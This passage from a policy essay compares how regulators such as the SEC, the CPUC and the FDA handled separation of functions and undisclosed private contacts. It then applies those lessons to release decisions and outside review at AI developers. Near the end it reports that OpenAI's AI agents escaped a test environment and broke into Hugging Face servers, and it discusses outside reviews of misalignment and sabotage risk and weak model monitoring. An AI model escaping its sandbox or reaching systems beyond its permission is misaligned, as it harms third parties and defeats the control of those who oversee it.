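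Congress could copy this arrangement for AI, but the investigators could then help write the agency's order, because the APA's exemption for matters that a court will later try afresh covers all of section 554, including the separation of staff. The jury would not have to accept anything in that order, but customers might leave a developer as soon as the agency announced that the developer's model was unsafe.

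### How the SEC's separation failed

At the SEC, lawyers in the Enforcement division prosecute cases, while an Adjudication group in the General Counsel's office writes confidential memoranda advising the commissioners on how to rule. The SEC had written rules to keep the two groups apart. But on 5 April 2022, its *Commission Statement Relating to Certain Administrative Adjudications* (2022) disclosed that Enforcement staff had obtained some of these memoranda.

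Administrative staff in Enforcement kept the division's electronic case files. Their job included collecting the memoranda that Enforcement lawyers had sent to the commissioners, which they took from databases run by the SEC's Office of the Secretary. According to the fuller account the SEC (2023) published 14 months later, those databases also held Adjudication's memoranda and had not been set up to keep Enforcement out. The staff did not distinguish between the two kinds of memoranda. They emailed many of Adjudication's to one another and uploaded some to a database that everyone in Enforcement could open, including the lawyers prosecuting the cases.

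| Cases | Number | What Enforcement's administrative staff obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle Cochran, an accountant | 1 | A memorandum on procedure in many cases, which they put in her case file |
| George Jarkesy | 1 | Nine memoranda about his case, seven of which they uploaded to his file |
| Other pending cases with memoranda of their own | 28 | At least one such memorandum each, with uploads in 20 cases |
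| Other pending cases | 61 | Only memoranda on procedure in many cases |

Senior people could have noticed the problem earlier. A weekly report to the heads of Enforcement described an Adjudication recommendation in February 2016, and 12 more reports did so between June 2019 and July 2020. From February 2019 to August 2020, administrative staff in New York also emailed several of the memoranda to an Enforcement supervisor and asked whether to file them. One concerned Jarkesy, whose case the supervisor helped oversee. Staff twice filed memoranda on the supervisor's instructions.

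The SEC identified the problem only after a vote on 28 September 2021, more than five years after the first of those reports. Prentice noted in Reuters that the agency had mentioned a control deficiency in a financial report that November, five months before it explained what had happened.

The SEC's reviewers interviewed more than 250 people and examined over 500,000 pages of emails and attachments. With help from an outside consulting firm, they also analysed more than 25 million rows of access logs. They found no evidence that anyone prosecuting any of the 28 cases had opened a memorandum about that case before the commissioners voted on it. At least one person assigned to a case against Mark Feathers did read a memorandum, but only after the commissioners had issued the order it concerned.

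The reviewers also looked for signs that Enforcement had used the information. In 23 of the 28 cases, it filed nothing between the day its staff first opened a memorandum and the day of the vote. In the other five, its filings were unrelated to the memorandum.

This is fairly strong evidence that the leak did not change the results, because filing dates do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But the SEC was investigating itself, and the General Counsel, whose office had written the memoranda, supervised the investigation. Daniel Goelzer, a former General Counsel, told Thomson Reuters in *Critics Press for Reform as SEC Fails to Separate Enforcement and Adjudicatory* that the failure was embarrassing, but he credited the agency with describing it candidly. Gorsuch was harsher in *Jarkesy*, where he cited the leak as an example of how unfair the SEC's system was. He did not mention that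 the supervisor had received each memorandum only after the commissioners approved its recommendation.

On 2 June 2023 the commissioners dropped all the affected cases in which they were still seeking a penalty or other remedy and had not issued a final order. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Mix-Up Leads It to Drop Cases Tied to KPMG Cheating, Cochran* (2023) reports 42 such cases, including those against two people at the centre of a cheating scandal at the accounting firm KPMG. In at least 46 other cases, the SEC lifted bans on working in parts of the securities industry.

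The SEC's *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2023) cited saving resources as the reason and took no position on whether the accused had done anything wrong. NCLA (2023), an advocacy group that represented Cochran and was suing for records of the leak, suspected that the agency wanted to avoid scrutiny. Either way, the SEC dismissed dozens of cases over a leak that it said had harmed nobody.

Nothing stopped people from breaking the written rule. Restricting access to a few databases would have prevented most of the damage. Access logs already existed, but they helped only after someone knew to look for a problem. An AI agency could store advice to the officials who decide where its testers cannot open it, and have someone outside both groups check the logs every month, though neither step would detect informal conversations between the groups.

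### One evaluator with three roles

One person can easily hold several conflicting roles in government testing of AI models. An evaluator at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, might negotiate access to Northgate's next model, run the tests and then advise officials on whether Northgate should release it.

As a negotiator, she needs Northgate's goodwill, because the company could refuse to share its next model. That gives her a reason to soften a bad result. As a tester, she may become attached to her own findings and dismiss Northgate's objections too quickly. As an adviser, she may be the only person in the room who understands the tests, so the officials would have trouble noticing either bias. Neither Northgate nor the public would know how she had described the model to the officials.

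Section 554(d) would not stop her, because her advice would not be part of a formal adjudication. Even if Congress required a formal adjudication, the exemption for tests might apply. Having OpenAI's experts in Washington during the review of GPT-5.6 probably improved the testing. It also let OpenAI explain its results in person, and no law required anyone to tell outside researchers what the company had said.

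The strongest objection to splitting these roles is that there are too few experts. If only six people in government can judge whether a model could break into a power company's network, and three of them are assigned to investigate, the deciding official can't consult those three and gets worse advice. The APA makes the shortage worse by also barring investigators from advising on factually related cases. Several developers' models could reportedly find the same software flaws as Fable 5, so an engineer who had investigated one of these models might have to stay out of decisions about the rest.

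Agencies have found partial answers. The NRC used to bar commissioners from privately consulting any of its staff on contested issues in a formal case. It then proposed to let them consult staff who were not investigating or litigating that case. Under this rule, an engineer can investigate one company's reactor and advise the commissioners about another's. According to an NRC rulemaking paper, ten of the 11 comment letters generally supported the revised rules, while one commenter was entirely dissatisfied with the new separation rule. The NRC also puts scientists and engineers on the boards that hear its cases, so the people deciding have some expertise of their own.

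The Energy Department is stricter when it fines contractors over nuclear safety. Its rule, also headed *Separation of functions* in the eCFR, bars anyone from helping to decide a contested penalty if they have been, are or will be responsible for investigating or prosecuting it. An agency that decides few such cases can follow such a rule more easily than one that reviews a new AI model every few weeks.

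For AI, the negotiating role is the easiest to split off, because arranging access to a model takes a lawyer or diplomat more than a hacking expert. Testing and advising are harder to separate in a small team. If the same engineer must do both, she can give her advice in writing and send Northgate a copy with any classified details removed. The official still gets the best expert available, and Northgate can point out mistakes before the official decides.

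## How contact rules failed at safety regulators

Most contact rules rely on people to report their own conversations, so they work only if people do. In three well-documented cases, officials and companies failed to report theirs. Two involve the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates both the safety and the prices of the state's private energy companies. The third involves the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs are safe and effective enough to sell. Much of the undisclosed discussion in California was about money, but the same commissioners also decided safety cases.

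### PG&E and the San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying a neighbourhood. The CPUC opened three investigations that could lead to penalties against the company. Mason (2017), in *Decision on Joint Motion*, sets out the contact rules at the time, which depended on the type of case:

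- In cases about general policy, companies could talk to commissioners privately without reporting it.
- In enforcement cases, including the pipeline investigations, they could not privately discuss the substance of the case with commissioners at all.
- In cases about one company's rates, they could meet a commissioner alone if they gave the other parties three days' notice and those parties got the same opportunity. They then had three working days to file an account of what they had said, but not of what the commissioner had said.

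In May 2013 the city of San Bruno requested the CPUC's records on the investigations. The city sued in February 2014, saying the agency had not complied, and eventually received more than 7,000 pages. In a July 2014 motion, the City of San Bruno (2014) alleged 41 improper contacts between PG&E and the CPUC's president, Michael Peevey, or his staff. The alleged contacts ran from March 2011 to April 2014, while Peevey was the commissioner assigned to the investigations.

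Most of the contacts involved Brian Cherry, PG&E's vice president for regulatory relations, who forwarded news articles, financial analysis and statements by executives. The city argued that this material bore directly on the size of the fine. State law required the commissioners to consider the size of the company's business, the gravity of the violations and the company's good faith in correcting them. In March 2013 the CPUC held two days of hearings on the financial question, where the parties cross-examined expert witnesses. Less than two weeks earlier, Cherry had sent Peevey articles about PG&E's quarterly loss with the message "Bad day for us today."

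The city conceded that some of these emails might look innocuous, but one from Peevey's chief of staff, Carol Brown, is harder to excuse. She told PG&E that she had talked with "the judge" and suggested two ways to respond, apparently to one of the city's motions. One was to send "a sweet note" saying the issue was moot.

PG&E's *Response to Motion of the City of San Bruno* stated in August 2014 that the company took the contact rules seriously. A month later, PG&E disclosed more emails, which it had found while reviewing five years of correspondence, according to POWER's *Four CPUC, PG&E Executives Fired Over Improper Emails*. In about 20 messages from January 2014, the company had tried to influence which judge would hear a case about its gas rates. Bay City News reported that the case was worth $1.29 billion and that the emails went to two commissioners and a senior staff member. ABA Journal's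 *Regulator fines utility $1.05M over emails lobbying for preferred administrative judge* reported that the lobbying worked.

The CPUC fined PG&E $1.05 million in November 2014, and a different judge took over the case. The commissioners also restricted the company's private contacts for a year and made its shareholders bear the cost of the five-month delay the investigation caused. The Associated Press (2014) put that cost at up to $400 million, though consumer advocates warned that it could be much lower. Another proposal before the commissioners had included no fine. Three PG&E executives lost their jobs, and Peevey did not seek another term, as Utility Dive reports.

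In November 2015 the CPUC opened a wider investigation into PG&E's private contacts in eight proceedings. One proceeding concerned a reward the company received for meeting energy-efficiency goals that consumer advocates said it had missed. KQED's *PG&E Could Face Steep Fines For Banned Exchanges With Regulators* adds that PG&E waited until 2014 to report a 2011 conversation about pipeline safety.

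PG&E agreed to an $86.5 million settlement with San Bruno, the neighbouring city of San Carlos, a consumer group and two offices within the CPUC. Only $1 million of it would go to the state as a fine. Robert Mason, a CPUC judge, considered that too little for "flagrant and pervasive" conduct and proposed $12 million. The commissioners adopted his figure in April 2018, which brought the total to $97.5 million, according to the Associated Press (2018). About three-quarters of the total was revenue that PG&E agreed not to collect from customers.

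Even then the CPUC did not have all the emails. PG&E had disclosed more on 21 September 2017, three weeks after Mason published his proposal. CPUC's *Order Extending Statutory Deadline* (2019) describes a second phase of the case, in which the parties added 97 documents. They filed a second settlement in July 2019, almost nine years after the explosion.

California's legislature amended the law on private contacts in 2016 through Senate Bill 215. The changes took effect in January 2017 and did not apply retroactively, so Mason judged PG&E's conduct under the old rules.

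### San Onofre and the meeting in Warsaw

In January 2012, contaminated steam leaked at the San Onofre nuclear plant, and its main owner, Southern California Edison, stopped operations. That October, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) opened a case to decide how much of the cost customers should pay. Because the case was about rates, Edison could meet commissioners privately if it followed the notice and reporting rules.

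On 26 March 2013 Peevey met Stephen Pickett, an Edison executive vice president, at an industry conference in Warsaw. They discussed how customers and shareholders might divide the costs if the plant closed permanently. Pickett took notes, which Peevey kept, and Edison did not report the meeting. The company closed the plant in June and later negotiated a settlement with consumer, environmental and labour groups. The CPUC approved the settlement in November 2014. Under its terms, customers would pay about $3.3 billion over ten years and shareholders of the plant's two main owners about $1.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fined $1 million for improper emails to state utility regulators* (2014).

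Edison disclosed the Warsaw meeting in February 2015, nearly two years late. CPUC's *Decision Affirming Violations of Rule 8.4 and Rule 1.1 and Imposing Sanctions* (2015) points out that the inquiry that led Edison to disclose the meeting came only after information about it had become public. Investigators from the state Attorney General's office had apparently found the notes when they searched Peevey's home. That search may have grown out of the PG&E scandal, since NGI, an energy news service, had cited reports that the same office was investigating the PG&E emails.

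Edison's defence relied on a gap in the rules, which covered only communications "between" an official and an interested person. In its *Response to Ruling and Appendix A Thru C*, the company argued that Peevey had done most of the talking and that Pickett had no authority to negotiate. The commissioners agreed that nobody had to report what an official said to a listener who stayed silent, and said only the legislature could change that. But they held that almost any reply other than a refusal to discuss the subject made the conversation reportable. Under such a rule, an official regulating AI could privately tell Northgate, the imaginary developer, which safety conditions she would accept, and Northgate would not have to report it if its representative said nothing.

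Pickett's account changed over time. In 2013 he told Edison that he had not spoken about the costs. By February 2015 he believed he had reacted briefly to at least one of Peevey's comments, and in April he recalled disagreeing with one. Edward Randolph, the head of the CPUC's energy division, had been in the room and remembered Pickett describing what a settlement should look like. The commissioners found Randolph more credible because he had nothing to gain. A senior CPUC official had therefore known about the meeting all along, but the reporting rule required only the company to file a notice.

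Edison then handed over hundreds of pages of records on a judge's orders, and the CPUC found seven more unreported contacts in them. In some of these, Peevey pressed Edison to fund climate research at the University of California. In May 2014 he asked an Edison official to pass on that the San Onofre case was on a "tight schedule" and that he would hate to see it slip. The official wrote the next day that Peevey had "in no way linked" the case to the funding. The settlement was later amended to include a greenhouse gas research programme, and the other parties had not known about Peevey's requests.

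In December 2015 the commissioners fined Edison $16.74 million, calculated as follows.

| Violation | Calculation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report the Warsaw meeting | One violation | $50,000 |
| Failing to report seven other contacts | 7 × $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Untrue testimony by Edison's president about his own contacts, which the CPUC considered unintentional | One violation | $30,000 |
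| Misleading the CPUC about the Warsaw meeting | 826 days × $20,000 | $16,520,000 |

Nearly 99% of the fine was for misleading the regulator about the Warsaw meeting. Failing to report the meeting cost Edison only $50,000, the most the law allowed for a single violation. If Edison had given a full and accurate account as soon as the meeting came to light, it could have argued for a much smaller penalty.

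Until then, the CPUC's largest fine for private contacts had been the $1.05 million PG&E paid for the emails about the judge. For several earlier violations, it had ordered training or issued a reprimand. The Edison fine was still small for a company of its size. Capitol Weekly noted that Edison's parent company had just reported a quarterly profit of $421 million. At that rate, it earned more than the fine every four days. The commissioners doubted that fines had much financial effect on such companies, and thought a fine deterred them mainly when it was large enough that they had to report it to investors.

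The CPUC's consumer advocacy office estimated the harm to customers at $648 million, the difference between the settlement and what the office had sought. The commissioners reasonably rejected this figure for lack of support, since a party that settles rarely gets everything it asked for. But they also left open whether the private contacts had affected the settlement at all.

The CPUC ordered Edison to publish a log of its future private contacts with commissioners and their advisers about the plant. The log had to show who took part, when and where they talked, for how long and on what general subject. Edison had already adopted a policy against private dinners with commissioners. In May 2016 Commissioner Catherine Sandoval reopened the record of the settlement, citing the unreported contacts. The CPUC announced that the parties would have to assess whether the settlement's terms were still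 reasonable.

### The FDA, Biogen and Aduhelm

The FDA allows private contact with a company that wants a drug approved. Its guidance encourages reviewers to talk to the company and calls for minutes of formal meetings within 30 days. Staff are also supposed to archive "substantive" telephone calls, but the guidance doesn't define the word and isn't binding.

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment later sold as Aduhelm, because an independent analysis predicted they would fail. In May Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the results with Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. At a formal meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together.

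*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) reports at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA over about a year. It was written by staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, working under Democratic chairs. Its detailed breakdown totals 118, with 52 working-group meetings and 66 other calls and email exchanges. The staff found no official record of those 66 beyond scheduling emails. Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the FDA, which had not archived all of them when it approved the drug.

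FDA staff and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for a panel of outside experts. The FDA had previously done this only nine times, always for cancer drugs. Its staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's section, so the panel would read the regulator's words as Biogen's. FDA statisticians had doubts about the evidence. From about October 2019 they received no more invitations to the working group, and they later got only two or three days to comment on the joint document.

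None of the 11 panel members recommended approving Aduhelm, but the FDA approved it in June 2021 by a faster route that it had never asked the panel about. That route accepts an indirect sign of benefit, in this case less plaque in the brain.

The consumer group Public Citizen had complained about the collaboration in December 2020 and January 2021. In response, the FDA reviewed its own conduct and wrote a report, which it finished eight days before approving the drug but did not publish. The FDA's reviewers could not determine how many contacts there had been. The committees' staff identified the 66 contacts without an official record during an 18-month investigation in which they examined more than 500,000 pages.

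The FDA's review defended the collaboration itself on the grounds that Alzheimer's patients badly needed better treatments, Dunn thought one of the trials might be "a home run", and FDA policy allowed staff to work closely with a company in those circumstances. The agency also told the committees that its scientists routinely meet company scientists at conferences. When the congressional report came out, the FDA maintained that its officials had acted appropriately, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022).

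Much of this argument is persuasive, because reviewers who have worked through a company's data should understand it better, and patients lose out if a promising drug fails because of a misunderstanding. The committees replied that the FDA had agreed to the collaboration before anyone had done the analysis needed to tell whether the drug was promising.

The value of close contact does not explain the missing records either. The FDA's own reviewers suggested that staff keep notes of such contacts, "even if just a bulleted email summary". They also concluded that the joint document was inappropriate when FDA offices disagreed so sharply.

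Government testers of AI models are in a similar position because they depend on developers for access and technical help. If the developer alone kept notes of their meetings, the government would have to ask the company it was evaluating what the two sides had said.

The committees recommended better record-keeping rather than penalties. In July 2021 the head of the FDA's new-drugs office had proposed regular training on documenting contacts with companies, but in August 2022 the agency was still carrying out its reviewers' recommendations. BioPharma Dive reports that Congress tightened the rules for the faster approval route at the end of 2022, but the change concerned evidence about drugs rather than private contacts.

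The approval stood, although the FDA narrowed it to a smaller group of patients a month later. Biogen had estimated that sales could peak at $18 billion a year, but Aduhelm earned only $3 million in 2021. Some major hospitals would not provide it, some major insurers would not pay for it, and in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies.

### How the contacts came to light

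The table treats PG&E's two sets of emails separately, because they came to light in different ways.

| Contacts | Time hidden | Who exposed them | Penalty and value at stake | Was the decision reopened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E's emails to Peevey about the explosion | Up to 3 years and 4 months | The city, through a records request and a lawsuit | Part of $97.5 million; the CPUC's penalty for the explosion was $1.6 billion | The penalty case was still pending, and a second commissioner withdrew from it |
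| PG&E's emails about choosing a judge | About 8 months | PG&E, after the city's motion | $1.05 million, plus up to $400 million for shareholders; a $1.29 billion rate case | The case was still pending and went to a different judge |
| Edison's meeting with Peevey in Warsaw | Nearly 2 years | Apparently state investigators, before Edison reported it | $16.74 million for this and other violations; a settlement of about $4.7 billion | Yes, in May 2016 |
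| The FDA's contacts with Biogen | Up to about 3½ years | Public Citizen, then congressional staff | None recommended; estimated peak sales of $18 billion a year | No, though the FDA narrowed the approved use |

None of these regulators discovered the contacts through routine monitoring, although their own officials had taken part in them. Peevey had received many of PG&E's emails himself, and the copies the city obtained came from the CPUC's files. The FDA investigated only after an outside group complained. PG&E deserves some credit for reporting the emails about the judge, but the city's lawsuit had already exposed other emails, and the company had reason to expect further scrutiny.

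Older cases fit the same pattern. A House subcommittee uncovered the lobbying over Channel 2, and the GAO found the weak filings at the FCC. The SEC itself discovered that its prosecutors' support staff had obtained confidential advice, but only after more than five years.

Internal checks can fail because the people with the power to order a search may be the ones who broke the rules. A junior lawyer at the California Public Utilities Commission who wanted to check the president's emails would have needed the cooperation of people who worked for him. Outsiders didn't need that cooperation and could force disclosure. The city of San Bruno could use the state's public records law and go to court, the Attorney General's investigators could search a home, and the congressional committees could demand documents from both the FDA and Biogen. Someone trying to uncover private contacts about an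 export-control order on an AI model would have fewer ways to force disclosure, because the law keeps export licensing information confidential and rules out ordinary court review.

Penalties also deter less when detection is unlikely. If a company expects to be caught one time in ten, a $50,000 fine for an unreported meeting has an expected cost of $5,000. That is trivial when the parties are dividing billions of dollars or when a frontier model's release date is at stake. Dismissal may deter executives more than fines do, because they cannot pass the loss of a job on to shareholders.

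All of this evidence comes from violations that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how common hidden contacts are or what share of them regulators catch. Regulators may do better than these cases suggest, because a violation that an agency notices early rarely becomes a scandal. In 2002, for example, a party to a CPUC case wrote to all the commissioners and openly sent copies to the other side. A judge reprimanded the party, and the matter attracted little attention. The contact rules may also have prevented many conversations, which would not appear in this evidence.

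Investigators found these contacts largely because people had written something down. Peevey and Pickett left handwritten notes, and PG&E's executives used email. A conversation that neither person recorded would probably have stayed secret.

Further searches also kept finding more contacts. The inquiry into Edison's late notice about Warsaw uncovered seven others, and PG&E was still finding emails three years after its first review. This suggests that the known cases are an undercount, by an unknown amount.

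## Release decisions inside AI companies

Anyone in California can ask a public agency for its records, which is how the city of San Bruno got PG&E's emails, but nobody can make that request of an AI developer. The Administrative Procedure Act and the Freedom of Information Act apply to federal agencies, so they don't cover a company safety board. Constitutional due process restrains only the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, but Congress had created Amtrak and the government permanently controlled the choice of most of its directors, neither of which is true of any AI developer.

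The members of a safety board may talk privately to anyone about a pending release, keep no notes and give no reasons. Many people have reason to approach them, including sales executives with a launch date to meet, investors, cloud suppliers, and White House officials like those who asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Any limits on this come from the company's own policies, its promises to state officials and a California law.

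### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI divides release decisions among staff, executives and directors. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends what safeguards the model needs. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees these decisions.

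OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when the company created it in May 2024 but left that September. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had often asked for more information before a final review. His testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, though this evidence became public only because of a trial.

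The committee's position also rests on promises to two states. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, allowed the change on conditions. According to Delaware News (2025), the nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* adds that within a year at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, had to have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI must also warn her of significant changes in its governance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Kolter would attend the company's board meetings and receive all the safety and security information its directors get.

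Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The rule extends to everything the committee's members do and decide. If an executive told a company director that a late launch would cost $200 million, the director could not lawfully give that any weight in a safety decision. But a violation would be hard to prove because it depends on the director's reasons, and a director who did give the cost weight would be unlikely to write that down.

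OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. An advisory group may check the decision at each stage, and a board committee has oversight.

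OpenAI publishes the results of its capability and safety tests in a document called a system card. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. This role is awkward because an incident may show that the group's own earlier advice was wrong.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that the company will sometimes give up a launch without a government order. But outsiders cannot learn from a system card or a short announcement who argued for releasing a model or what they said.

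It also matters whom the testers work for. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the work into other teams. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team and told The Next Web that the leaders for each area of risk report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). If that is right, the testers at least do not answer to the managers who want to ship the product.

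### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who worked from written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the reports with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors but does not vote on releases. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

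Anthropic has since begun publishing long reports on the risks from its models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on redactions, on changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports, and on the review it carries out before employees start using a new model. Claude, the family of models being assessed, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils made up of Google employees, and no outside trust or nonprofit appoints them. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council must approve a response plan. Before general release, one of the company's governance bodies must also find the written safety argument adequate. The company publishes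 model cards, its equivalent of system cards, but not always when a model comes out. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later.

None of these three companies' published safety frameworks restricts private approaches to the people who decide on a release, or requires anyone to log such approaches. Ordinary corporate conflict-of-interest rules do not stop the head of sales from visiting one of those people privately the night before a vote.

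### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use those assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and then comply with it;
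- publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, with a summary of the risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

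A company may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI announced its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). It covers models the company has released and, for some risks, models that only its employees use.

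SB 53 does not specify who should make release decisions, and it does not require companies to record votes, dissents or private attempts to influence those decisions. Its most useful provision here requires companies to follow their published frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to log such attempts, keeping the log would become a legal obligation. But no company has to make that promise, and a $1 million penalty is small for a business that earns billions.

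### The disputed approvals for GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which OpenAI's directors considered three additions to GPT-4. Altman told them that the joint board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

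The directors also learned that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, an employee mentioned the test to one director in a hallway as she was leaving a board meeting. When a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used GPT-4. Microsoft later acknowledged that a small group of Bing users had received results from an early version of the model, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

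Hagey recounts a third dispute, about GPT-4 Turbo. Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought the model did not need to go to the joint board. She asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not given that advice.

OpenAI has answered its former directors mainly by citing the law firm WilmerHale's inquiry into their dismissal of Altman in November 2023. After Toner criticised Altman publicly in 2024, the chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the inquiry had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security. That finding concerns the directors' motives and does not settle whether Altman described the approvals accurately. Toner is not a neutral witness, since she voted to remove him, and Altman may have misunderstood what the joint board had agreed to.

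The episode involves misinformation rather than lobbying, but the remedy is much the same. The directors had no list of approvals they could check themselves, so they relied on the chief executive, who wanted the release, to tell them whether the safety check had happened. Toner found the discrepancy because she asked for the paperwork. With a shared register of signed approvals, she could have checked before the meeting.

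### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A safety board also depends on staff willing to bring it bad news. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case stemmed from a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

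ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied firing the three over safety or for speaking out, but did not specify what they had done. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

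Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the fired researchers addressed a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. A company has good reason to dismiss someone who passes on instructions for breaking out of its test environment, for example. But employees who do not know what they may share will probably tell outside evaluators much less than they are allowed to. If OpenAI and METR had kept an agreed log of their conversations, with a note of what each side could share, Korbak could have used it to defend himself, or the company to show what he did wrong.

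SB 53 offers little help in such a dispute. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator, even one the company has hired.

### What Anthropic's outside reviewers could see

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, and its work shows how much a company's public record can leave out. In March 2026, METR saw the full report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) summarizes the redactions.

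The next review was more critical. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of that argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave little credit to the safeguards or the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

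Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence they read was true.

The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto it or redact any part. The company made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes. Anthropic acted well in this case, but Jurkovic and colleagues could publish their criticism of the company only because it let them.

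Anthropic then loosened its terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from October six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that the company gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information.

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models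 had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

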